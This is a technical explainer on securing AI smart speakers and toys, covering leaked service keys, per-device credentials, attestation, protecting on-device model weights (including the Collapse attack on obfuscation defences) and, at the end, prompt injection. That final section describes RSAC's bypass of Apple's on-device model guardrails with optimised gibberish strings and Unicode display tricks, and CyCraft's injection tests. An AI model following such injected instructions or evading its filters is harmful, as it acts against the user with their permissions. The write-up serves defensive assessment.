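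In July, Rabbit said that an employee it had since dismissed had leaked the code. It had already been moving its keys into a separate secrets manager, starting with those that gave access to personal information. Based on its logs, Rabbit believed the only abuse had been defamatory emails to staff, a few journalists and members of the group. Later that month, in *penetration test results and security measures to protect data security*, it wrote that an outside audit had confirmed that every key ever stored in the code had been revoked, and that the incident "was not caused by a breach of our security systems".

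404 Media's *Rabbit Says Breach 'Not Caused by a Breach'* rejected that description because insider leaks are a common way for companies to get hacked. Emily, a member of Rabbitude, told the outlet that the keys should never have been in the code. She was right about the design, because anyone who can read source code can get the keys in it, including people who have no reason to use the service.

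Rabbit also played down the data behind the ElevenLabs key as "pseudo-anonymized", explaining that someone could have downloaded an answer about the weather in San Francisco without learning who had asked. That is weak protection when the answers themselves contain personal details. In February 2026, the staff of two US senators examined the network traffic of a Miko 3, a talking robot for children. They found what appeared to be all of the toy's spoken replies since December 2025 on a publicly accessible server, according to a letter published by Senator Blackburn's office (2026). *Blumenthal & Blackburn Demand Answers from Toy Maker for Exposing Sensitive Data*, from Senator Blumenthal's office, reports that the replies often included names, even though they were only the robot's half of the conversations. Miko took the files down after receiving the letter.

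Someone who jailbreaks a used R1 needs physical access to the device and can read only what one previous owner left on it, but the ElevenLabs key worked from anywhere and covered every customer, more than 100,000 people by Emily's count. Owners who had never modified their R1 and had installed every update were just as exposed, and they had no way to find out.

### A separate credential for each device

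Rabbit's keys leaked from inside the company. A maker that puts a shared key in its firmware or phone app gives that key to every customer. Encrypting the key there doesn't help much because the app has to contain the means to decrypt it. Makers still ship keys this way. In October 2026, *No Fix for Guangzhou Juan IoT Technology EseeCloud* (gHale, 2026) reported hard-coded credentials among three unfixed flaws in an app for managing security cameras. Attackers could use the flaws to take control of the cameras.

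Keys to outside services belong on the maker's server. The speaker sends its request there, and the server checks which speaker it is, adds the key and forwards the request. The maker controls this server but still has to secure it. *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a survey by the security company Wiz, which found 3,074 internet-exposed servers that do this job with a program called LiteLLM. Of these, 294 accepted an example administrator key, which gave access to the real keys stored there.

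The speaker must identify itself to the maker's server. In a good design, its chip generates a pair of keys in the factory. The private key never leaves the chip, and the maker records the public one. When the speaker connects, the server sends it a random number, the chip signs the number, and the server checks the signature with the public key. If the private key were stored in a file, an owner with root access could copy it to many other computers. When the key stays in the chip, the owner can still use the chip to sign but cannot copy the key, so any abuse ends when someone unplugs the speaker.

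After checking the signature, the server issues a token, a signed pass that specifies which speaker it is for, what the speaker may do and when the pass expires. If tokens last an hour, a stolen one soon becomes useless. A short lifetime helps mainly against theft, because anyone who steals the server's signing key can forge new tokens for any speaker. That key therefore needs at least as much protection as the keys for outside services. Two US agencies, NIST and CISA, have finalised guidance on protecting tokens from forgery, theft and misuse (Pogorelec, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery*).

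The server also has to count requests and spending for each speaker and refuse anything above the limit.

### The cost of one leak

Suppose a maker has sold 100,000 speakers, and each sends 50 requests a day to a cloud model that costs the maker $0.005 per request. To handle busy periods, the maker's account with the model provider allows 100 requests a second on top of normal traffic. The leak lasts 40 days, the time Rabbitude had access before Rabbit began replacing keys. The price is an assumption, and the losses are proportional to it.

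With a shared key, the thief can use all the spare capacity:

100 requests per second × 86,400 seconds × 40 days = 345,600,000 requests

345,600,000 requests × $0.005 = $1,728,000

With one speaker's credential and a server limit of 200 requests a day, the loss is much smaller:

200 requests × 40 days = 8,000 requests

8,000 requests × $0.005 = $40

| | Shared key | One speaker's credential |
|---|---|---|
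| Cost over 40 days | $1,728,000 | $40 |
| Households whose stored data it could open | Up to 100,000 | 1 |
| Speakers that lose service when the maker cancels it | All 100,000, if the key is in the firmware | 1 |

A maker would probably notice the first thief before day 40, because $43,200 a day is more than the $25,000 it normally spends. A more patient thief could take a tenth as much, which would add 17% to the daily bill and cost the maker $172,800 over 40 days. If each speaker had its own credentials, a thief would have to steal them from 43,200 speakers to do $1,728,000 of damage.

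The $40 also depends on the thief being able to keep renewing the token, for instance by keeping the speaker. Someone who copies only a one-hour token gets at most a day's allowance, worth $1.

### When the server doesn't check whose data it is

A modified device exposes only one household's data only if the server checks that the device's token covers the data requested. Fortune (2026) reports that Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his DJI Romo robot vacuum with a game controller. With the help of an AI coding assistant, he worked out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers and extracted the token that proved he owned it. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries. He could have watched their camera feeds, switched on their microphones and drawn floor plans of strangers' homes.

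DJI's Romo vacuum exchanges messages with its owner's app through a central server, which should send each customer only the messages from their own devices. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, a person logged in with one device's token could read the traffic of other devices, including DJI's home battery stations. DJI had given each vacuum its own token but had not limited what the token could access, so a stolen token gave an attacker nearly as much access as a stolen shared key would have.

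A similar check was missing at Bondu, which makes a stuffed toy that talks with children using cloud models from OpenAI and Google. Thacker (2026) reports in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that a friend, Joel, found the address of Bondu's administration console and logged in with an ordinary Google account. The login established who Joel was (authentication), but the server did not check whether Joel was allowed in (authorisation). The console contained children's names and birth dates and a transcript of every conversation. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that there were more than 50,000 transcripts. A separate flaw let anyone who guessed a child's ID number retrieve that child's profile.

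The console could also update the toys' firmware. Secure boot would have restricted an intruder to versions Bondu had signed, but someone could still have restarted toys in thousands of homes. Bondu took the console offline ten minutes after its chief executive received the full report, which was a little over two hours after Joel's first email to customer support. Its logs showed no other intruders. Bondu had also limited the damage by deleting audio recordings after a set period and not building a way to listen to live conversations.

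Azdoufal also found a larger exposure in the Eiliko, a companion robot that uses a language model. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises The Verge's investigation. Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations and more than 31,000 profiles of children. To test this, a reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes the next day. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes.

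He also edited the robot's stored memory, and it then called the reporter by the wrong name and claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. Some guardrails still worked, and the robot warned against getting into a stranger's car, but in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. The reporter's robot was new and nobody had opened it. Secure boot could not have prevented any of this, because the altered memory came from the company's own servers.

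### Attestation as a condition of service

A hardware key identifies the speaker but not the software it is running. A maker can add attestation, so that the server issues a token only to a speaker whose software fingerprint is on its list of approved versions. The chip signs the fingerprint, a record of whether the bootloader is locked, and a random number from the server. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old signed response.

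The result proves that some genuine speaker started approved software, but not that this speaker is the machine making the request. In a relay, the owner of a modified speaker forwards the server's random number to an unmodified one and sends back its answer. To make this harder, the chip can create a new key pair and include the public key in the signed statement. The server then requires every later request to be signed with the matching private key. A relay now needs the unmodified speaker to sign each request, and approved software should refuse to sign requests it didn't write. This protection can fail if someone exploits a bug in the approved software while it is running.

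A flaw in the boot ROM undermines attestation, because an attacker whose code runs first may be able to report the fingerprint of approved software while starting something else. Extracting the attestation key is worse, because whoever has it can sign statements for devices that don't exist. Many older Android phones share an attestation key with a large batch of other phones, so that apps cannot use it to track a single phone. People have extracted such keys and used them to pass modified phones off as approved ones. Google can revoke a key, but every unmodified phone in the batch then fails the check too. Newer phones receive individual certificates that expire, for the same reason that speakers should have individual tokens.

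Attestation also shuts out people who have done nothing wrong. On recent Android versions, Play Integrity, Google's attestation service for Android apps, gives its strictest verdict only to phones with a security update from the past year. A phone whose maker has stopped issuing updates cannot meet that standard. GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for security, fails even the ordinary check for certified devices, although it starts from a locked bootloader with its own signatures. The R1, by contrast, could have passed a check of its software's fingerprint in 2024 despite its outdated security patches.

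Makers have fair arguments for requiring attestation. They pay for every request, a script on a laptop can pass for a speaker without it, and it may be the only way to detect that a reseller has altered a speaker or replaced its circuit board. Owners can answer that they paid for the service as well as the hardware, and that a maker could end a working product's life by removing its version from the approved list. For a product like the 2017 Echo Spot, which has a boot ROM flaw that anyone can reach over USB, the maker would have to either exclude every unit or accept attestations that prove very little.

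The case for attestation is weak when the risk is a higher bill for the maker. In the worked example, a limit on the server already caps the loss at $1 a day per speaker, whatever software the speaker runs. The case is stronger when the risk falls on someone else. If a speaker fails the check, the server can keep answering ordinary questions, refuse to open doors, and notify the account holder's phone that the speaker is running unapproved software. The message alerts the buyer of a bugged speaker to a change they could not have seen from the outside, and an owner who made the change can ignore it.

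### Limits for the example speaker

The example speaker has a boot ROM flaw, so its maker should assume that a skilled owner can extract a key from the main processor. A separate security chip would keep the key out of reach. Without one, the owner can use the key to pass a laptop off as the speaker and run the cloud model from it. This would cost the maker up to $1 a day, which may be less than the cost of preventing it.

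Unlocking the front door remotely needs stricter rules than accessing the cloud model. The server should issue a token that authorizes questions and messages but not unlocking, and require a fresh signature from the speaker's hardware key for each remote unlock command. Someone who copies the token can still read the household's messages for up to an hour but cannot open the door. A thief who takes the speaker can obtain signatures until the maker cancels the speaker's key on the server.

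An assessor can try most of this with two speakers registered to two accounts.

| Test | Result to expect |
|---|---|
| Search the firmware and the phone app for keys | Nothing that works for more than one speaker |
| Request the second speaker's messages with the first one's token | Refused |
| Replace an ID number in a request with the other account's | Refused |
| Log in to the maker's staff pages with an outside account | Refused |
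| Open the web address of a stored recording without logging in | Refused |
| Send 201 requests in one day from a modified speaker | The last one refused |
| Remove a speaker from its account, then use its old token | Refused at once, even if the token has not expired |
| Have the maker replace all its provider keys | Both speakers keep working |

People need some persuading to run the last test because it involves the live service. Rabbit first replaced its keys in a hurry, after the story was already public, and it interrupted the service and missed a key.

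## Keeping the model's weights secret on the device

A maker has no way to revoke a copied model, whereas it can cancel a stolen service key within minutes. Preventing copying takes memory and engineering time and slows the model. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on how much the maker would lose if the weights became public, which for some makers is very little.

### Whether to try

Gemini Nano runs on desktop computers as well as Android phones. On desktops, Google's Chrome browser stores it as an ordinary file, weights.bin, whose size the security company Bitdefender gives as 4 GB. In May 2026, some users mistook the file for a virus or spyware. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) explained that Chrome downloads the file by default, uses it for features such as scam detection, and has begun to offer a setting that removes it.

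According to Chrome for Developers' *Model management in Chrome* (2025), Chrome tests the speed of the computer's graphics processor and then picks a model variant, for example one with 2 billion or 4 billion parameters. Every update is a complete new download because the weights can differ too much between versions for a patch to be practical. The computer's owner can still copy the model file like any other file.

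People have already shared copies of Gemini Nano's weights. *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0*, a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, offers weights that a user took from a 2024 test version of Chrome, and a second page on the site repeats it. The uploader also described how to run the model separately from Chrome's AI features. That was an early version, and the current file may be harder to reuse.

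Google has since given attackers little reason to steal Gemini Nano's weights. On 2 April 2026 it released Gemma 4, a model whose weights anyone can download. *Announcing Gemma 4 in the AICore Developer Preview* (Chou and Chang, 2026) calls Gemma 4 the foundation of the next Gemini Nano. Its Apache licence permits commercial use and modification (Android Developers Blog, 2026). 9to5Google's *Google previews Gemini Nano 4 for Android AICore, coming this year* (2026) reports that Gemini Nano 4 Fast comes from the smaller Gemma 4 E2B and Gemini Nano 4 Full from the larger E4B. The Hugging Face model card *litert-community/gemma-4-E2B-it-litert-lm* describes Gemma 4 itself as "available through Android AI Core as Gemini Nano".

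*Want Google’s smartest Gemini features?* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that seven phones supported Gemini Nano 4 by late August. Google adds its own performance optimisations, so the model file on those phones may differ from the public one. Still, someone who got past Android's protections would obtain little that they could not have downloaded legally.

A company that trained its own model has more to protect. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *TZ-LLM* that developing a model can cost millions of dollars and that a company could lose its lead over competitors if its model leaked. Many makers are somewhere in between, because they start from an open model and train it further on private data, such as transcripts of people talking to smart speakers. Such a maker owns the difference between the original weights and the fine-tuned ones, and an attacker can download the original weights.

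Anyone who can use a model can imitate it, even if its weights are secret, by collecting its answers and training another model on them. Researchers call this black-box extraction. The imitation is usually worse than the original and takes time and computing power to make. Protecting the weights can at best force a thief to use this slower method.

### What each level of protection leaves readable

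The levels of protection differ mainly in where readable weights exist and for how long.

Weights stored in an unencrypted file can be read even when the device is off. Wang and colleagues cite an earlier study that found that most phone apps left their models unprotected and that others encrypted only the file.

Apple offers app developers this kind of encryption through Core ML, its framework for running models inside apps. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026), a security consultant's account of trying to break the encryption, describes how it works. Apple's development software encrypts the model with AES-128, a standard cipher, and uploads the key to Apple. The app fetches the key when it first starts, and FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, stores the key and decrypts the model.

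Pastuszak worked out much of the file format but could not decrypt the file, because Apple had made the code that requests and stores the key very hard to follow. Pastuszak then attached a debugger to the running app and got the model to return predictions for chosen inputs, though this did not reveal the weights. Such access may be enough for a thief who wants a free image classifier, and a thief who wants to train an imitation can collect as many predictions as the phone can produce. The decrypted copy of the model also stays in memory for as long as the model is loaded.

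Android's AICore, the system service that runs Gemini Nano, keeps the model file away from apps, but it holds the weights in readable form in its memory, where someone with root access can extract them. Chrome similarly lets web pages use Gemini Nano without letting them read its file.

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is the first level of protection that root access alone does not defeat. If the whole model runs in the TEE, the weights are readable only there, and only from when the TEE decrypts them until it clears them from memory. A less demanding alternative is to split the model between the TEE and the ordinary chip. The ordinary chip then does most of the arithmetic with disguised weights, so secrecy depends on how well they are disguised.

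| Protection | Where readable weights exist | When | What an owner with root access gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | Storage and ordinary memory | Always | The model |
| Encrypted file | Ordinary memory | While the model is loaded | The model, with more work |
| Access only through the operating system | Memory of a system service, and storage if the file is plain | While the model is loaded, or always | The model |
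| Whole model in a TEE | TEE memory | From decryption until the TEE clears it | An encrypted file |
| Split model | TEE memory | While the TEE prepares a disguised copy | Disguised weights |

### A whole model in TrustZone

Most phones and many smart speakers have Arm processors, whose trusted execution environment (TEE) is called TrustZone. Device makers typically use it for small jobs such as storing keys. Wang and colleagues wanted to run a complete language model in it, and they first measured the effect of moving the software over without changing it.

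The test model was Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters at 8 bits each, or about 8 GB. TrustZone can protect only eight regions of memory, and each must be one unbroken stretch. Phones have at most 24 GB of memory, so permanently reserving 8 GB would leave too little for other apps. When the TEE instead requested memory after a question arrived, the model needed 11.6 seconds before it could start on the question. The operating system took up to 4.2 seconds to move other programs' data out of the way, starting the software took 2.3 seconds, and decrypting the weights took 0.9. Reading the file took most of the remaining time.

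It then took another 164 seconds to process a prompt of 512 tokens. The board has a neural processing unit (NPU), a part of the chip built for this kind of arithmetic, which processes prompts 12.5 times as fast as the main processor. But the ordinary operating system controls the NPU. Moving its driver into the TEE would add an estimated 60,000 lines to the code that must be free of exploitable bugs, and each handover between the TEE and the ordinary operating system would take 32 milliseconds.

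TZ-LLM, built by Wang and colleagues, shortens the wait by overlapping the steps. A language model uses its layers in a fixed order, so the TEE can determine in advance which weights it will need next. While the NPU computes one layer, the device reads the weights for a later one from storage, and the main processor allocates memory for them and decrypts them. The encrypted weights go directly into newly allocated ordinary memory, which TrustZone then locks before the TEE decrypts them.

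After finishing an answer, TZ-LLM can keep the model's first layers in secure memory so that the next request starts at once. If other apps need space, it releases the last layers first, which keeps the protected region in one piece. TZ-LLM does not use an alternative method that can protect scattered pages of memory, because that method slowed other apps by up to 9.8% for as long as it was on.

This design splits the NPU driver between the ordinary operating system and the TEE. The operating system keeps the large part that schedules jobs and manages power, while the TEE has about 1,000 lines of code that start its own jobs. When a TEE job reaches the front of the queue, the TEE blocks ordinary software from the NPU's controls, waits for any running job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read secure memory. Otherwise, an ordinary job that was still running could copy the weights. The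 TEE also numbers its jobs so that a hostile operating system cannot replay or reorder them.

Wang and colleagues tested four models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters on an Orange Pi 5 Plus, a small computer with 16 GB of memory. They filled the memory to show the worst case.

| TZ-LLM compared with | Delay before the first token | Speed of generation |
|---|---|---|
| Simple port to TrustZone | 76.1–90.9% shorter | 0.9–23.2% faster |
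| Unprotected model, loaded from storage for each request | 5.2–28.3% longer | 1.3–4.9% slower |
| Unprotected model, already in memory | 8.1–21.2% longer on two benchmarks; an overhead of 2.5–3.7 times on short chats | 1.3–4.9% slower |

Once the model has started to answer, the protection barely slows it down. The delay before the first word is a bigger problem, especially for short requests, because there is little computation to overlap with loading the weights. Most requests to a smart speaker are short. Keeping more of the weights in secure memory reduces the delay, but uses more of the memory that the design was meant to save.

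TZ-LLM suits models that use all their weights for every request. If a model is made of separate experts, TZ-LLM loads all of them, including those the request does not need. Apple's AFM 3 Core Advanced is made of separate experts, so it would lose much of its advantage under TZ-LLM unless someone changed the loading step.

The security argument also has limits. TrustZone does not encrypt memory, so someone who reads the memory chips directly can read the weights. Wang and colleagues exclude this attack from their threat model, along with attacks that use side channels, which are clues such as timing or power use. TZ-LLM reveals the size of each block of weights and the duration of each NPU job, which may expose the model's structure but not the values of its weights. The design also relies on secure boot to load the right software into the TEE. On a chip with a flaw like that of the second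 Echo Dot or the Rabbit R1, an attacker's code can run before that software does.

### Splitting the work with disguised weights

Researchers who want to use an ordinary graphics chip or NPU without trusting it can take advantage of how language models compute. Most of the weights are in large matrices, and most of the work consists of multiplying an input X by such a matrix W. The input has one row of numbers for each token. The TEE can leave this multiplication to the ordinary chip, provided that it hands over a disguised matrix, O(W), in place of W:

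1. The TEE computes O(W) and puts it in ordinary memory.
2. The ordinary chip computes X·O(W).
3. The TEE removes the effect of the disguise and obtains XW.

The obvious disguise is to add a matrix R of random numbers. The chip then computes

X(W + R) = XW + XR

and the TEE subtracts XR. This hides W very well, but the TEE has to compute XR itself, which is as much work as computing XW. Designers therefore choose an R with a simpler structure. In a low-rank mask, R is the product ABᵀ of two narrow matrices. If W has n rows and n columns, A and B each have n rows but only r columns, and r is the rank. The TEE can multiply X by A and the small result by Bᵀ, and never has to work with the full matrix.

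With n = 2,048 and r = 8, the multiplications for each token are:

Full product XW: 2,048 × 2,048 = 4,194,304

Recovery: (2,048 × 8) + (8 × 2,048) = 32,768

32,768 ÷ 4,194,304 = 0.0078, or 0.78%

The TEE does less than 1% of the arithmetic but can account for a far larger share of the delay. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, timed one block of BERT-Base, a small language model, under a defence called ArrowCloak. The block took 923 milliseconds, including 6 of computation on the graphics chip, 390 of moving data back and forth, and 461 of recovery in the TEE. Their TEE code was in Python, and a commercial version would be faster. A maker should still ask for delays measured on the actual device, because a count of multiplications leaves out the transfers.

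Other disguises take even less computation. A sparse mask changes a small fraction of the numbers in W, a permutation reorders the columns, and scaling multiplies each column by a secret number. The TEE can reverse all of these quickly, but they leave a lot of W intact.

### How a public model gives the columns away

A two-by-two matrix is enough to show the weakness. Each column is a pair of numbers, so it can be drawn as an arrow. Scaling a column changes the arrow's length and reordering the columns changes their positions in the matrix, but neither changes the arrow's direction.

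| | First column | Second column |
|---|---|---|
| Private weights W | (3, 4) | (1, 2) |
| After scaling by 2 and by 5 | (6, 8) | (5, 10) |
| After swapping: the disguised matrix | (5, 10) | (6, 8) |
| Public base model | (3.1, 3.9) | (0.9, 2.0) |

The attacker sees the last two rows. To compare the columns' directions, they divide the lower number in each column by the upper one. The ratios are 2.00 and 1.33 for the disguised columns, and 1.26 and 2.22 for the public columns. Matching the closest ratios pairs the disguised column (5, 10) with the public column (0.9, 2.0), and (6, 8) with (3.1, 3.9), which undoes the swap.

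The attacker then shrinks each disguised column to the length of the matching public column. This gives (2.99, 3.99) and (0.98, 1.96), which are closer to the private weights than the public model was. These columns contain most of what the maker's private training added, and a little further training can correct their lengths.

The private and public versions of a column usually point in similar directions, because further training tends to change weights only slightly. Two unrelated columns almost never do, because real columns have hundreds or thousands of numbers. With only two numbers per column, many columns would point in similar directions and the attacker would make mistakes in matching them.

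Adding a low-rank mask does not fix this. A mask of rank 8 can change a column of 2,048 numbers in only 8 independent directions, leaving the other 2,040 unchanged. A sparse mask leaves nearly every number unchanged, so it barely changes the column's direction.

### The Collapse attack

In September 2026 Zhou and colleagues, who work at Tsinghua University, showed that this weakness is common to a whole family of defences. They examined seven published schemes and found that each is a special case of one formula:

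O(W) = (W + S + L) D Π

S is a sparse mask, L is a low-rank mask, D is the scaling and Π is the permutation. An attack on the full formula therefore threatens all seven and any combination of them.

The attacker in the study owns the device and controls everything outside the TEE. They know which public model the maker started from, because existing fingerprinting techniques can reveal it. They can also record every disguised matrix and query the model to label a set of examples at most 1% the size of the original training set.

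The attack, called Collapse, first compares several disguised versions of the same matrix to work out which columns correspond. It then isolates the low-rank masks, which differ between versions while the underlying weights stay the same. After removing the masks, it matches the columns to those of the public model and briefly trains the result on the labelled examples.

Some defences change their masks regularly so that an attacker cannot learn much about any one of them. This can backfire against Collapse, because each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more frequent changes can make the model easier to steal.

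They tested the attack on five of the schemes (NNSplitter, LoRO, TSQP, TransLinkGuard and ArrowCloak) and on the full formula. The protected models were BERT-Base, the image model ViT-Base, and the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of the language model Qwen2.5. The tasks were image classification and three kinds of text classification, such as deciding whether a review is positive. The table gives the average accuracy of the attacker's copy after training on the labelled examples.

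| What the attacker starts from | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The real weights | 91.1% |
| Weights recovered by Collapse | 90.0–90.6%, depending on the defence |
| The public base model | 62.5% |
| The disguised weights as they are | 39.6–41.1%, depending on the defence |

The last row shows why the designers of these schemes believed in them. An attacker who copies the disguised weights does worse than one who ignores them and starts from the public model. After Collapse, the copy is about one percentage point short of what the attacker would have with no protection.

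Zhou and colleagues also propose a fix. Before releasing the matrix, the TEE mixes its columns so that each one the attacker sees combines two originals, and it mixes the rows in the same way. This hides the original directions. The BERT block that took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak took 903 with this method. The stolen copy's average accuracy fell to 62.2%, about what the attacker could get from the public model alone.

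The paper tests the repaired defence against the existing attack, leaves attacks adapted to the repair for future work, and claims no formal guarantee. The average also hides variation between tasks. On one task, the copy of the smaller Qwen model reached 66.9%, compared with 51.2% from the public model, so the disguised weights may still have helped the attacker there. Several of the defences that Collapse broke had also resisted the attacks their own designers tried, so a maker should treat the repair as unproven until someone has seriously tried to break it.

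The attack has been shown on a narrower range of cases than the headline suggests. The largest model tested had half as many parameters as the example speaker's, and every task had a short list of possible answers. A conversational model could lose quality in ways these tests would not detect. The attack also depends on a public model related to the protected one. An attacker would not have one if the company had trained its model from scratch and never published a version, a case the study did not test. However, a maker that fine-tunes Gemma 4 meets the attack's conditions exactly.

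### Stronger disguises and a different split

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Amulet*, mix whole matrices instead of pairs of columns. They multiply each weight matrix on both sides by random matrices, chosen so that the mask on the output of one layer cancels against the mask on the next. With P, Q₀ and Q₁ as the random matrices, one layer works like this:

(P X Q₀) × (Q₀⁻¹ W Q₁) = P X W Q₁

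The result is the correct output, disguised in a new way, and it can go straight into the next layer. The TEE only has to disguise the input at the start and recover the output at the end, so data crosses its boundary twice, however many layers the model has. Between the multiplications, a model also applies simple functions to individual numbers, such as replacing negative values with zero. Applying these functions to a mixed matrix would make the correct output impossible to recover, so Amulet temporarily switches to a disguise that only shuffles the numbers and hides them in a larger matrix.

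On a laptop with Intel's TEE, SGX, inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected graphics chip. It was still 8 to 9 times as fast as running everything in the TEE. The models ranged from small image classifiers to GPT-2-xl, a language model from 2019 with about 1.5 billion parameters. Storage grew by 32% for a small image model and by 204% for a larger one of the same type.

Masking would take more memory and preparation time on a speaker. The random matrices turn 4-bit weights into arbitrary decimal numbers, and at 16 bits each, the speaker's 3 billion weights would take up 6 GB instead of 1.5 GB. Each inference also needs fresh masks, which took 0.7 seconds to prepare for the smallest GPT-2. The TEE can prepare them while the device is idle, but a model that writes text runs once for every token. If every run needed new masks, a 60-token answer would need 43 seconds of preparation.

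Mao and colleagues prove that what the attacker sees of a layer contains no information about its weights. This is a much stronger claim than that of the schemes Collapse broke, but the proof takes the layers one at a time and assumes independent masks. In the attention block, the part of a language model that relates tokens to each other, Amulet uses some masks twice. If W₁ and W₂ are the block's value and output matrices, an attacker can multiply their disguised versions:

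(N⁻¹ W₁ S) × (S⁻¹ W₂ N) = N⁻¹ (W₁W₂) N

The mask S disappears, and the result has the same eigenvalues as W₁W₂. Eigenvalues are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches what it multiplies. Comparing these eigenvalues with those of a public model could reveal which model the maker started from. That is much less than recovering the weights, but it means the proof for single layers does not extend to the whole model.

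*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) chooses which parts of the model to protect by how much each would help a thief. In the paper's breakdown, the attention and feed-forward matrices stay in the TEE, along with any small add-on matrices from fine-tuning, and the graphics chip handles simpler steps. But the abstract says the graphics chip performs most matrix multiplications, on encrypted data. An assessor would have to examine the code to find out which weights leave the TEE.

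The prototype generated 8.4 tokens a second, compared with 1.8 for a version running entirely in the TEE and 17.4 on the graphics chip without protection. It was tested on a desktop computer with a high-end graphics card, using a version of Llama 2 cut down to four layers; the smallest complete Llama 2 has 32. Nayan and colleagues assume an attacker with ordinary user access to the device, who is less powerful than a speaker's owner with root access.

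### Which option suits the example speaker

The example speaker's boot ROM flaw may let an owner replace the TEE's software or extract the key that decrypts the model. Every protection stronger than storing the model as a plain file then depends on a chip that the owner can take over. Encrypting the file is still worth doing because it takes only an afternoon and stops casual copying, but the maker should expect one skilled owner to succeed and publish the result.

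The sensible choice for this speaker is an on-device model whose theft would not harm the maker. The model only has to handle timers, lights and short questions, which an open model can do. Gemma 4 E2B, for instance, takes up 2.6 GB of storage and about 1.5 GB of memory on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobby computer. According to the model card on Hugging Face, it generates 7.6 tokens a second there without an AI accelerator. At that speed, a 12-token command to the lights would take 1.6 seconds to generate, and a 60-token answer about 8 seconds. The maker can put anything it wants to keep private in the cloud model. The speaker still has to check that the local file is the maker's own, because someone could alter the model even if its weights are public.

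A maker with a valuable private model should wait for a chip without a known boot flaw and then put the whole model in TrustZone. This is easier on a speaker than on a phone, which has to share its memory among dozens of apps. A speaker with 4 GB can permanently reserve 1.5 GB for the model and load it once at power-on. Most of the delay that TZ-LLM is designed to hide would then occur only at start-up. The maker could also assign the NPU to the TEE permanently, as long as another part of the chip listens for the wake word.

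The owner can still open the case and try to read the memory chips. This takes better equipment and more skill than an attack with a cable and a soldering iron, but it only has to succeed on one speaker to expose the weights. The added difficulty gives the maker time, perhaps enough for the model to go out of date.

Splitting the model would be the wrong choice here. If the maker started from a public model, Collapse applies. If not, the speaker would still have to transfer data between the TEE and the ordinary chip for every token, and the split would give a weaker guarantee than TrustZone does.

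An assessor can start by checking whether the update server sends the model unencrypted to anyone who requests the latest version. If it does, an attacker can get the weights without a speaker. The assessor can then test the maker's claims on a development unit with root access. They should search ordinary memory for a known stretch of the weights while the speaker is answering a question, and again after the model has unloaded. They should also ask which public model the maker started from, and whether the protection has been tested against an attacker who knew which model it was.

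## Testing an assistant against hostile text

An attacker can use prompt injection without defeating any of the checks described so far. When the owner of the example speaker asks for the day's messages, the model may treat part of a stranger's message as an instruction, and the speaker then acts on it with the owner's permissions.

Running the model on the device hides the message from the cloud operator and from anyone watching the network, but it does not separate instructions from content. The speaker's software joins the system prompt, the owner's request and the stranger's message into one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its answer from the whole sequence. Special tokens mark where each part begins, and training teaches the model to give priority to the developer and the user. That priority is a learned tendency, so it sometimes fails, whereas an operating system enforces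 a file permission every time. Data can still leave the home if an attacker gets the assistant to send a message or open a web address.

### Apple's on-device model

Apps on recent iPhones and Macs can use Apple's on-device model, but only through the operating system. *Rotten Apples* describes how researchers at RSAC, which runs a large security conference, got past the model's guardrails. As far as they could tell, Apple filters both the model's input and its output, and a request fails if either filter finds unsafe content.

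The researchers imagined an app that processes emails, web pages or PDFs, and an attacker who controls only part of that text. The attacker wants the app to display something the filters would normally block, such as a phishing message. For the attack to work, the model has to abandon the app's task, and the result has to pass both filters.

To redirect the model, the researchers used a kind of string they had described in 2024, which a program finds by optimisation. It looks like gibberish to a person but makes the model carry out whatever instruction the attacker attaches to it. The string also works in the middle of ordinary text, and the attacker can reuse it with different instructions.

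The filters had a different weakness. Unicode, the standard for encoding text, includes characters that control how text is displayed, for instance when a sentence mixes Arabic and English. The researchers used these characters to make the stored text differ from what appears on screen. The filters checked the stored text and did not flag it.

For the test, they wrote a set of app tasks, such as changing a text to American spelling, and a set of offensive or harmful sentences. They collected a third set of paragraphs from random Wikipedia articles. Each prompt combined one random item from each of the three sets. The attack succeeded with 76 of 100 prompts, which puts the true rate for prompts of this kind between about 67% and 83% at 95% confidence.

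RSAC counted an attack as successful when the model returned the chosen sentence, and did not measure harm in real apps. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* suggests that an attacker might have reached health data in a fitness app or family videos in an editing app, and SecurityWeek's *Apple Intelligence AI Guardrails Bypassed in New Attack* repeats the warning, but neither article describes an attack on such an app. The damage depends on which data and functions a developer has connected to the model, according to the technical account. For example, an app that only corrects spelling could display an insult but could not send out anyone's health data.

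RSAC's estimate that between 100,000 and more than 1 million people were using exposed apps is also rough. RSAC started from the number of App Store reviews and assumed that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one, which by itself produces a tenfold range.

RSAC reported the attack to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. RSAC had seen no sign of anyone using the attack in the meantime. Its account doesn't include a success rate for the updated systems.

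An earlier test had less severe results. In June 2025 the security company CyCraft tried 196 injections on a beta version of the same model. CyCraft's *A First Look* reports that the model and its filters blocked 70.4% of them, so about 30% succeeded. CyCraft took its test cases from published research, while RSAC used an optimised string and a method chosen to evade the filters. A maker that tests only with published prompts will probably underestimate what a determined attacker can do.

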